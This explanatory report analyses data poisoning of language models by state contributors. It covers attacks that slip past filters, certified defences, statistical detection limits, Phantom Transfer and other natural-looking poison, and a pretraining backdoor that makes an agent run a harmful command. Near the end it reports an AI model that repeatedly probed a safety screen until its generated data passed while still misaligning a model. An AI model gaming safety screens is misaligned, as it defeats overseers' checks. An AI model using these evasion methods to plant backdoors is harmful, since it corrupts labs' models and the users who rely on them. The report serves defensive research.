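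The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, about 124 messages in the email experiment, and had to succeed whichever detector the defender ran. The best attack raised the spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and the film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The poison passed the detectors partly because the poisoned examples lay close together, so each had normal-looking neighbours, and partly because the final classifier fitted the poisoned examples well.

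Attackers who ignored the filters did much worse. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the detectors. Even an improved version of one reached only 10% error on the email data, because its poisoned examples fit the classifier poorly and one detector removed them.

The setting favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacker had the clean training data and the test set, and the poison only had to be whole-number word counts, so it might not have formed a readable sentence. But the task was harder than planting a backdoor, because raising the average error means changing the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

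### Attackers with partial knowledge

Koh and colleagues also gave the attacker wrong information about how the defender trained the classifier. Most attacks still worked when the defender used a different loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) or stopped training early. But the detector that scored how badly a classifier fitted each example regained much of its power. Its scores depend on the defender's own model, so an attacker with the wrong model cannot predict them well.

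Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, went further and did not tell the attacker which defence the victim used. Regression models predict a number, such as a house price or the interest rate on a loan. The attacker knew the training data and the model, and assumed only that a defender would reject points far from the model's predictions. The attack maximised

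α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker cares about damage.

At α = 0.1, with nearly all the weight on avoiding detection, most of the defences left the model less accurate than no defence at all. A defence can reduce accuracy by discarding honest points and keeping the poison. The stealthy poison did less damage per point, so the attacker gave up some effectiveness to avoid detection. The experiments also used far more poison than a state would need for a backdoor, often over a tenth of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence that uses the model's uncertainty to decide which points to reject, but its main advantage appears when poison exceeds about 20–30% of the data.

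These results suggest that knowing the general type of filter is often enough. Exact knowledge can still help a lot, as it did for the attackers who knew CleanBase's embedding model.

Feedback could supply much of that knowledge. If a contributor learns whether each document passed, each well-chosen document can halve the range in which the threshold might lie. Ten such documents would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range.

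### Defences with a guarantee

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. In their 2017 work, Steinhardt and colleagues showed how to calculate a ceiling on the damage from every possible attack, for simple classifiers behind a fixed filter. Let F be the set of all examples that the filter would pass, and ε the amount of poison relative to the clean data. For any classifier θ, define:

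U(θ) = average loss on the clean data + ε × largest loss on any example in F

For any classifier θ, let U(θ) be its loss on the clean data plus the most loss that poison admitted by the filter could add. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so that total cannot exceed U(θ), whatever poison the attacker sends. The trained classifier's loss on the clean data is part of the total, so it cannot exceed U(θ) either. For example, if some classifier has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 1 on anything the filter admits, then 3% poison cannot push the trained classifier's clean loss above 0.08. The defender looks for the θ with the lowest U(θ).

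The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- New data resembles the training data, so that a low loss on one means a low loss on the other.
- The filter does not remove anything important from the clean data.
- The loss function is convex, which means roughly that it has no false valleys in which training could get stuck. Neural networks do not satisfy this.

The calculation also requires the clean data, so a laboratory could use this method to compare filters on old datasets but not to certify a new delivery.

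On two image tasks, the upper bounds on the damage from poisoning were low. The strongest attack found against the fixed filter produced an error rate of at most 4%, even with 30% poison. Film reviews, with 89,527 distinct words, were much harder to protect.

Later guarantees mostly come from voting. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) protects classifiers against a limited number of inserted or removed examples. The defender splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and takes the majority's answer. One poisoned document can corrupt only the model whose part contains it. If 250 documents corrupt 250 models, each corrupted model can switch its vote from the right answer to a wrong one, cutting the right answer's lead by two. The right answer is safe only if it was ahead by more than 500 votes, which takes at least 501 models. Each of 501 language models trained this way would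 be far weaker than one trained on all the data, so no laboratory would split its data among them.

*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) obtains a similar guarantee by averaging classifiers trained on random samples of the data. Newer methods do not need many models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) applies to the type of training used for neural networks and can handle backdoors. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies standard training procedures without modifying them. But mixed-integer programs generally become very hard to solve as they grow, so exact guarantees for models with billions of parameters are probably many years away.

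### A limit on testing the whole delivery

A laboratory might ask only whether a delivery contains any poison, which is a simpler question than which documents are poisoned. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats backdoor detection as a statistical test of this kind. Such a test has a true-alarm rate (the chance of an alarm when there is poison) and a false-alarm rate (the chance of an alarm when there is none). The largest possible gap between the two rates is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned deliveries, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions.

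A few standard inequalities put a number on this gap. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing document x from clean text and q(x) the probability of drawing it from the attacker's poison. Suppose each of the n delivered documents is independently poisoned with probability m/n, which gives m poisoned documents on average. The chi-squared divergence between poison and clean text is:

C = Σ (q(x) − p(x))² / p(x)

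C is 0 if the two are identical, and infinite if the poison contains something that clean text never does. The limit follows in three steps:

1. A document in the delivery comes from a mixture that differs from clean text only m/n times as much as pure poison does. The divergence uses squared differences, so for one document it is (m/n)²C.
2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of difference, is never larger than the chi-squared divergence, and it adds up over independent documents. For the whole delivery it is at most n(m/n)²C, or m²C/n.
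3. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Therefore:

true-alarm rate − false-alarm rate ≤ m√(C/(2n))

With 250 poisoned documents among 100 million and C = 1, the gap is at most 1.8 percentage points. A test that flags 5% of clean deliveries would flag at most 6.8% of poisoned ones. Pichler and colleagues also prove a simpler limit, m times the total variation distance between the distributions of single poisoned and clean documents. With 250 poisoned documents, this limit is informative only if that distance is below 0.004.

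The same formula applies if the test uses only a filter's decisions. For a filter with true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f, C is (t − f)²/(f(1 − f)). A filter that catches 90% of poison and flags 1% of clean text has a C of about 80, which allows a gap of at most 16 points. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which 225 correct flags were too few to detect among a million false ones.

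### What the limit assumes

The protection disappears if the poison has one tell-tale feature. If every poisoned document contains a feature that a share r of clean documents also contain, C is at least 1/r − 1. The table shows the smallest C consistent with each feature and the limit at that value, for 250 poisoned documents among 100 million:

| Clean documents with the feature | Smallest C | Largest possible gap |
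|---|---|---|
| One in two | 1 | 1.8 points |
| One in 1,000 | 999 | 56 points |
| One in a million | 999,999 | no limit |

In the last case, about 100 clean documents would contain the feature, give or take 10, and the poison would add 250 more, so any laboratory that counted the feature would notice the increase.

This is a problem for someone planting a backdoor. The trigger usually has to be rare, or ordinary users would set it off by accident. A rare trigger in every poisoned document makes C large. But the laboratory does not know which feature to count, and if it checks millions of phrases, some will look suspicious by chance, so a moderately rare trigger may still escape detection. A planted opinion needs no trigger, and its documents could have a much smaller C.

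Screening can also test whether documents are independent of one another. If each poisoned document looks typical but all of them tell the same story, comparing them can reveal poisoning that would not show in any single document. Honest documents are not independent either, because newspapers reprint agency reports, but this mostly just makes the poisoning harder to detect.

The limit also assumes that the attacker scatters the poison at random. If all 250 documents were in one group of 10,000, the formula would give that group an uninformative limit of more than 100%.

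An adversary would find it hard to keep C as low as 1 for whole documents, because tiny differences between tokens multiply. If a document has 1,000 independently chosen tokens, each with a divergence of 0.001, C is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 1.7. At 0.01 per token, it is about 21,000. A perfect test could therefore catch all but the most exact imitation. No laboratory has such a test, because it requires the exact probability of every document in both clean text and poison. Real detectors use only a few scores, for which C can be far smaller.

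A laboratory with a good score can detect poison well without knowing everything about it. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, studied when a rare component in a large sample becomes detectable. They showed that higher criticism, a method that looks for an excess of extreme scores at many thresholds at once, reaches the theoretical limit of detection for a broad class of mixtures, even when the component's rarity is unknown.

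None of this limits how much poison a filter can delete.

### When a backdoor looks like a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues make a more basic objection to outlier detectors in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor is no different from any other feature a model learns.

Their examples come from images. In one experiment, they added hats to training pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to label pictures of other things as cats when they contained a hat. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, so there is no obvious basis for a detector to flag them. In another example, nobody had changed the data. A model trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, tended to label an unrelated picture "tennis ball" when someone added a tennis ball to it. An attacker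 could exploit that association just as well as a planted one.

National archives are full of habits of phrasing. If a country's newspapers nearly always follow a ministry's name with praise, a model may learn to praise whatever follows the name. The text would be the same whether an editor followed house style or an intelligence agency wanted that result, so no test of the text alone could distinguish the two causes.

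Every detector relies on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify the main ones. Clustering and spectral methods assume that a model represents poisoned and clean examples differently. Other defences assume that the trigger has a certain form, or that training on poisoned examples does not improve the model's performance on clean ones. Voting defences assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in many examples. An attacker who knows which assumption a filter relies on can try to design poisoned examples that violate it.

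Pichler and colleagues prove a related result for detectors designed without assumptions about the attacker. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector does no better than guessing against some combination of clean data and backdoor, even when it is given the exact distribution of clean data. If the number of possible examples is finite, they give a minimum number of training examples that the detector needs. For texts of only ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that minimum is roughly 10²² for a 10% error rate, if clean and poisoned text may overlap by 1%.

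This result describes the worst case over all possible data and all attacks, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific situations. Real attackers have to change a model's behaviour with a limited number of documents, which tends to leave some regularity. TraceGuard also relies on that regularity, and the adaptive image attacks that defeated SPECTRE became much easier to detect when they used more poison.

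Khaddaj and colleagues built their own detector on this idea. They assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and measured a feature's strength by how much one more example containing it changes the model's output on similar examples. They tested the detector in eight settings on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small models on random subsets in each to estimate these effects. Before filtering, the models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. After the team removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, the models classified 83–85% correctly in every setting, but accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older method, which assumes that poison does not help with clean data, did slightly better in six settings but much worse in one.

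The assumption failed at first in one setting with 5% poison. Training subsets containing half the dataset already had so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using subsets of 30% instead fixed this.

The method handles the hat problem sensibly because it looks for influence instead of strangeness. However, it would also flag a harmless feature that was stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because an attacker could exploit such a feature too, but for a laboratory deciding whether a partner state has cheated, it would be a false alarm. Training 100,000 models is also infeasible for a large corpus, although estimates of influence that need less computation might work.

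### Secret filters and random thresholds

Steinhardt and colleagues point out that security specialists consider it poor practice to rely on secrecy, a view that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Hiding the filters may not be enough, because determined attackers can often work out the details of a system for themselves. But Kerckhoffs's principle does allow a secret key, which the owner can replace if it leaks. A laboratory could likewise publish the general design of its screening and keep only the scoring model and the thresholds secret.

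A secret scoring model probably protects training data better than a secret threshold on a score that anyone can compute. Experiments with partly informed attackers give this some support. One of Koh and colleagues' five detectors became much stronger when the attacker had the wrong model, though the other four hardly changed.

If a laboratory sets its filter thresholds at random, even an attacker who knows the design can't be sure what will pass. Suppose 250 poisoned documents score just below the usual threshold, and the laboratory uses a stricter one 20% of the time. If it draws a new threshold for each document, it catches about 50 of them, and the attacker can compensate by sending about 63 more. If it draws one threshold for the whole delivery, there is an 80% chance that all 250 pass and a 20% chance that none do. The single draw may be the better deterrent, because sending more documents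 doesn't improve the attacker's odds.

In either case, the attacker can aim for the strictest threshold and accept a weaker effect. Koh and colleagues' attackers did something similar by preparing for all five detectors at once, and still raised the spam classifier's error rate to 24%. Chen, Li and colleagues' guarantee comes from randomly choosing training examples, so it does not show that random thresholds work.

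Withholding feedback takes little effort and stops contributors from finding the threshold by trial and error. A state can still test whether its backdoor works, but only after the model is trained, and the result does not show which documents passed.

### Choosing the filter after the delivery

The order of moves also matters. Let E(P, f) be the effect of poison P when the laboratory uses filter f. Then:

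max over P of min over f of E(P, f) ≤ min over f of max over P of E(P, f)

On the left, the laboratory picks the best filter for the poison it has received. On the right, the attacker picks the best poison for a filter it already knows. In principle, moving second can only help the laboratory, but in practice the laboratory cannot pick the best filter because it does not know which documents are poisoned.

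Suppose there are two filters, and each misses a kind of poison that the other catches. If the laboratory announces which filter it will use, the attacker always gets through. If the attacker has to deliver the data first and the laboratory then picks a filter at random, the attacker gets through half the time. If the laboratory runs both, neither kind gets through, though there may be twice as many false alarms. An unpredictable choice is therefore most useful when running every filter would discard too much honest text, and it doesn't help against poison that passes them all.

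An attacker will find it much harder to prepare for a filter invented after the data was delivered. The laboratory should therefore keep every delivery in its original form, with a record of who sent it, and screen it again as detectors improve. The attacker has to commit first, as Anthropic noted, so one effective filter is enough to catch old poison, even if it is developed later.

Rescreening becomes easier if someone discovers a planted behaviour in the finished model, because the laboratory then knows what to look for and avoids much of the problem of telling backdoors from natural features. *UTrace* (2024) is part of a line of research on tracing successful attacks to their source, and it covers models that several parties train together. Tracing comes too late to protect people who have already used the model, and removing the poison's influence may require retraining the model.

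### Letting contributors check the screening

Keeping the filters secret conflicts with the contributors' interest in fair treatment. If the filters remove 30% of the documents in a state's language, that state will want to know whether the laboratory applied the same rules to everyone. A laboratory that chooses its filter after seeing the deliveries could choose one that hurts a contributor it dislikes.

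Cryptographic commitments could reconcile some of these interests, though nobody appears to have tested them for this purpose. Before receiving any data, the laboratory would publish a hash of its filter code, scoring model and thresholds. The hash would expose any later change to these settings without revealing them. The laboratory would have to include a long random string in what it hashes, because a contributor could otherwise guess likely thresholds and compare their hashes. Each state would then deliver its corpus, and the laboratory would reveal the settings after screening so that contributors could rerun the filter on their own documents.

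Fixing the filter in secret before contributions arrive and revealing it afterward would give up the advantage of choosing it last, but attackers still could not see it before they delivered their data. This would work properly only once per filter, since the next round of contributors would know the old settings. Revealing the filter would also show a dishonest state exactly which of its documents had passed. An independent auditor could check the screening without revealing the filter to contributors, but every state would have to trust the auditor, who would become another target for espionage.

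## Tests of the filters against poison made to look natural

An attacker who knows the filters can try to write poison that contains nothing they screen for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues tested defences against such poison and gave the defenders more help than any real laboratory would have. Most of the defences made little or no difference. However, several would have failed because of the experiment's design, whatever the poison looked like, so some of the results are much better evidence than others.

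### Eleven defences and four targets

The team fine-tuned models on versions of Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 requests and answers. The answers in the poisoned versions were short, looked harmless and did not openly mention the attack's target, but models trained on them came to favour it. The researchers arbitrarily chose Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom as targets. They measured the attack success rate by asking each trained model in 50 different ways to name its favourite religion, country or the like, and counting how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

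The eleven defences included a baseline that removed 10% of the examples at random. The others were:

- A word-frequency filter, in two versions. The basic version compared the data with ordinary Alpaca answers, and the informed version compared it with a clean copy of the same dataset.
- A judge, which is a language model that reads the examples and flags suspicious ones. The basic judge knew nothing about the attack, while the informed judge received a full description of it, including the target.
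- Paraphrasing, in which a model reworded every answer.
- Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and an isolation forest.
- A classifier that the team trained on real samples of the poison.

The poison worked to some extent on seven models from five families, including GPT-4.1, Llama and Qwen. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model the laboratory will train. But the strength of the effect was hard to predict. The Reagan dataset had a success rate of 96% on one Qwen model and 6% on one of Google's Gemma models.

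### What the filters caught in other datasets

Because a filter that catches nothing may be badly built, the team also tested the filters on poison from earlier research. On a standard backdoor dataset, in which an unusual trigger word marks the poisoned examples, the basic word-frequency filter and the basic judge both caught 100% of the poison. The word-frequency filter raised no false alarms. The judge also flagged 6% of the unpoisoned examples, but these were objectionable for other reasons.

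Two harder datasets used harmless-looking facts to change a model's character. The informed judge caught all the poison in both, while the informed word filter caught all of it in one and none in the other. The team also rebuilt two attacks that hide a code in ordinary answers to multiple-choice questions. A judge given the codebook removed all 1,035 coded examples from each dataset and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

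The filters were evidently competent, but the basic versions only had to find poison that contained a conspicuous word. No laboratory will have the codebook for a state's attack.

### Flagging poison no more often than clean text

None of the four filters in the main detection test flagged more than 6% of the Phantom Transfer poison:

| Filter | Poison flagged, across the four targets | Clean data flagged |
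|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3–5.4% | not reported |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4–5.8% | not reported |

The basic word filter did barely better than flagging examples at random. The basic judge did worse, because it flagged a larger share of the clean dataset than of any poisoned one. If a laboratory deleted everything this judge flagged from a delivery of mixed clean and poisoned text, the poison's share of the data would rise.

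Most of the flagged examples had little to do with the attack. The word filter flagged examples for their code formatting, and the basic judge flagged answers that seemed misaligned in ways unrelated to the attack. The informed judge found examples loosely connected to the target, such as a party checklist in the United Kingdom dataset that included "bin liners", a British term. Such examples were too rare for removing them to stop the attack.

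### How much of the attack survived

The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini on the data that each defence let through. With two models and four targets, each defence has eight results:

| Defence | Average attack success rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 58% | 33–80% |
| Word frequency, basic | 59% | 10–86% |
| Word frequency, informed | 60% | 20–88% |
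| Judge, basic | 57% | 31–74% |
| Judge, informed | 51% | 22–68% |
| Paraphrasing | 36% | 8–60% |

Paraphrasing cut the average success rate by more than a third but did not stop the attack. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from both paraphrasing and the informed judge as marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing. For GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the success rate on the Reagan dataset from 78% to 24%. On the United Kingdom dataset, the same model's rate rose from 36% to 52%, but each rate comes from only 50 questions, so a difference of that size could be chance.

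The team tested the remaining defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. After filtering by the four detectors that use embeddings, the attack still succeeded between 30% and 82% of the time:

| Target | Random removal of 10% | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
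| Reagan | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

The classifier in the last column sorted examples into five kinds, one clean and four poisoned. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Discarding every example it did not label clean eliminated the preference for Stalin but did not change the preference for the United Kingdom.

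### What a fully poisoned dataset cannot test

In the main runs, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so the results for the embedding detectors are almost uninformative. Clustering, spectral methods and isolation forests detect a minority that differs from the rest, and here there was no clean majority. The team also ran them on embeddings from a ready-made model, although activation clustering and spectral signatures were designed for the activations of a model trained on the suspect data.

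When every training example is poisoned, the attack's success rate after filtering is also a poor measure of any filter that deletes examples. If a filter had caught 90% of the poison, the remaining 5,200 examples would still all have been poisoned, and the attack could still have succeeded. In a separate test on Gemma-3, 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests were enough to make the model name the target more than half the time.

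The detection rates for the word filters and the judges do not have this problem, because neither needs most of the delivery to be clean. A word filter compares the data with an outside reference, and a judge can assess an example by its content. Their failure is the strongest evidence in the paper. They would probably fail on smaller amounts of the same poison too, since an example that looks ordinary to an informed judge would look just as ordinary among clean ones.

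In one test, the team mixed 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones to build a backdoor version in which the model favoured Catholicism mainly when the request mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped it. But half of a dataset is far more poison than most contributors could supply, and the backdoor worked much less well when the two subjects were swapped. Some natural-looking poison is also easier to find. The best detector that Furukawa and Oprea tested caught 39% of the ordinary-looking poison from a different attack, at a more realistic share of about 2% of the data.

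The tests had other limits. The answers were short, which gave the filters few words to examine and restricts the attack to data where short answers are normal. The attack only shifted preferences, and the experiments covered fine-tuning, not pretraining. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless, but they did not test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern. The paper's subtitle originally described data-level defences as "insufficient" against poisoning and now reads "Data Poisoning can Survive Data-Level Defences". The milder wording fits the evidence better, because the same filters caught all of the standard backdoor examples.

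### Weak traces in a large dataset

The classifier's small advantage over guessing means the poison left a trace. A trace too weak to identify single examples can still be obvious across thousands. Suppose a classifier flags 70% of clean examples and 75% of poisoned ones, which makes it nearly useless for deciding what to delete. In a fully poisoned dataset of 52,000 examples, it would flag about 2,600 more than expected in a clean dataset of the same size, a difference of about 25 standard deviations.

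Honest collections differ from one another by much more than five percentage points, so an excess of that size would not prove tampering. The team's classifier was also trained on samples of the poison it was meant to detect, which a laboratory would not have.

Questioning the trained model revealed more in one case. When the researchers asked models with the Reagan preference direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, a separate model flagged something suspicious in 100% of the evaluations, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. An automated auditing program called Petri barely distinguished the two. Direct questions worked much less well on the backdoored models, which behave normally unless someone raises a particular subject.

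### When the poison has to mention its subject

Draganov and colleagues had reported more mixed results in their 2025 study, *Insider Training*. It compared poisoned fine-tuning data with an attack on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader gave extra credit for praising either turkeys (the bird) or the United Kingdom, and the attacker added requests that gave the model a chance to do so. The filters flagged these shares of the poison:

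| Attack | Judge | Word frequency | Embedding comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, turkeys | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning, United Kingdom | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning, turkeys | 19% | 32% | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, United Kingdom, new requests | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning, United Kingdom, existing requests | 23% | 6% | 11% |

Most of the filters did no better on the fine-tuning poison than random removal, which caught about 10% of it. They did much better against the reinforcement-learning attack on turkeys, where the embedding comparison caught 68% of the poison and flagged only 1% of the clean requests.

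The likely reason is that those requests had to be about turkeys, which only 0.1% of Alpaca examples mention. The United Kingdom appears in 2.2%, so requests about it blend in better. The fine-tuning poison did not need to mention its subject at all. This suggests that filters have the best chance of catching a state's poison when the state's goal requires documents on a subject that is rare in the rest of the corpus.

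Catching poison did not always weaken the attack. The preference for the target fell after filtering in nearly every reinforcement-learning run, but in the United Kingdom runs it fell about as much when data was removed at random. The team could not rule out chance variation in training. The filters had a consistent advantage only in the turkey runs.

### The price in volume

Hiding a message from the filters may also make it harder for the model to learn, so the attacker might need far more poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Both datasets were 40% poisoned, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors, where 250 poisoned documents were enough at every corpus size they tested.

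The two results are compatible if clean data counteracts some kinds of poison more than others. Clean documents almost never contain a rare trigger, so they don't teach the model how to respond to it. But they contain many opinions about countries, religions and leaders, and each one may shift a planted preference back towards normal.

Nobody has tested whether the 40% figure applies to pretraining. If it did, an attacker would need about 62 million poisoned documents in a corpus of 155 million, compared with 250 for the gibberish backdoor. A smaller shift in preference might require fewer.

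### Does natural text survive further training?

Poison that looks natural may also fade sooner during post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes a test with planted claims that one company's products were better than a rival's. Some claims appeared in conversations that labelled the speakers, which a filter could easily spot, and others appeared as plain text with no labels. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. The researchers then gave the models clean instruction tuning, a type of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, and measured how much more often they preferred the favoured company than unpoisoned models did:

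| Model size (parameters) | Labelled conversations | Unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +7.4 points | +9.0 points |
| 150 million | +5.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +4.9 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +2.6 | −0.3 |

Before instruction tuning, the largest model had learned the preference almost equally well from both formats, with shifts of 19.0 and 18.2 points. Instruction tuning removed the entire effect of the unmarked text but left about a seventh of the effect of the labelled conversations. The labelled poison may have survived better because it resembled the conversations used to test the tuned model.

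This is weak evidence that making poison look natural reduces its effect. The two smallest models retained more from the unmarked text, and the effects in the two largest are so small that the difference between formats could be noise. There is clearer evidence that clean instruction tuning removed most of this kind of poison from larger models, whatever its format.

Hu and colleagues got quite a different result in October 2026 with a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a fixed, harmful command. They compared two kinds of poisoned pretraining document. One imitated conversations in which an agent ran the command. The other stated the association between the trigger and the command in ordinary prose, such as technical notes. Poison again made up 0.1% of the tokens. After clean post-training, they counted a test prompt as a success if the model produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

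When the trigger occurred naturally in users' requests, poisoning the 4-billion-parameter model with prose succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations. With a rare trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%. The natural-looking prose was much more effective and also less conspicuous. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a belief from the prose, which it can act on in new situations, but learns a pattern of response from the conversations, which later training overwrites. The prose documents also came in more styles, which may explain part of the difference.

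The backdoor grew stronger with model size, while the planted product preference mostly faded. This difference may be due more to the kind of behaviour than to the format. Ordinary post-training gives a model plenty of practice at answering questions fairly, but seldom involves a command tied to a particular trigger. The backdoor also had to succeed only once in 32 tries, which is much easier than changing the average preference.

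Hu and colleagues argue that filters would struggle with their prose poison because there is little of it and it lacks the format of a conversation, but they did not test any filters. Their argument is convincing for perplexity filters and quality classifiers, but less so for detectors that count short strings. The planted command was always the same, and 0.1% of their corpus is about 500,000 documents. If the command was absent from the laboratory's reference corpus, such a detector should find it easily.

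The attacker could send fewer documents, but the attack would be much weaker. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the command appeared on only 1.4% of test prompts, in a single training run. Even 2,500 repetitions of a string missing from the reference would probably stand out. A behaviour that did not depend on a fixed string would be harder to find this way, but Hu and colleagues did not test whether pretraining poison can plant such a behaviour as durably.

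### What a large contributor can afford

Most outsiders could not carry out an attack whose success depends on the share of the data it poisons. In a corpus of one billion documents, a 0.1% share is one million documents. At the survival rate estimated for poisoned web comments, about 0.13%, an outsider would have to try to poison roughly 770 million pages to reach that share. A state that supplies a tenth of the corpus could reach it by poisoning 1% of the documents it supplies.

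The poisoned share of the whole corpus is the contributor's share multiplied by the fraction of its own delivery that it poisons. The table gives the fraction needed for two targets, 0.1% as in the backdoor experiment and 40% as in the test of shares:

| Contributor's share of the corpus | To poison 0.1% of the corpus | To poison 40% of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | impossible | impossible |
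| 1% | 10% of the delivery | impossible |
| 10% | 1% | impossible |
| 50% | 0.2% | 80% |

A state is unlikely to supply half of a large model's training data, but it could easily supply half of the text in its own language. It is an open question whether the effect of planting a preference in one language depends on the poison's share of that language's text or its share of the whole corpus. If it depends on the share of the language's text, small languages would be the most exposed.

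*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reported that an AI model with repeated access to a safety screen eventually produced training data that passed the screen and still made a small model misaligned. An outsider with a copy of the filters could try this too, but a state has the computing power to make many more attempts and to train test models on the results.

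The contributor also chooses the honest documents in a delivery. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding similar clean examples to poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen a backdoor that the poison alone barely teaches. A laboratory that trained a small test model on only the suspicious documents in a delivery could therefore see little sign of a backdoor, then create one by training on everything. It should run such tests on the suspicious documents mixed with the rest of the delivery, and preferably with other contributors' text as well.

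Submitting a large volume of poison creates its own risk of detection. One OC4 operation's $10 million budget would pay $10 per document for a million documents, but only 2.5 cents per document for 400 million, or 40% of the billion-document corpus. Nobody can hire writers at that price, so models would have to write nearly all of the text. Bulk text from a few models may share patterns that comparing whole deliveries could reveal.

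A detector's flags would also be correct more often because the poison would no longer be rare. If the best detector in Furukawa and Oprea's test kept the same error rates, about 95% of its flags would be correct in a delivery that was 40% poisoned, compared with less than 1% when 250 documents in a million are poisoned. Those error rates might not hold if the detector learned what is normal from the delivery itself.
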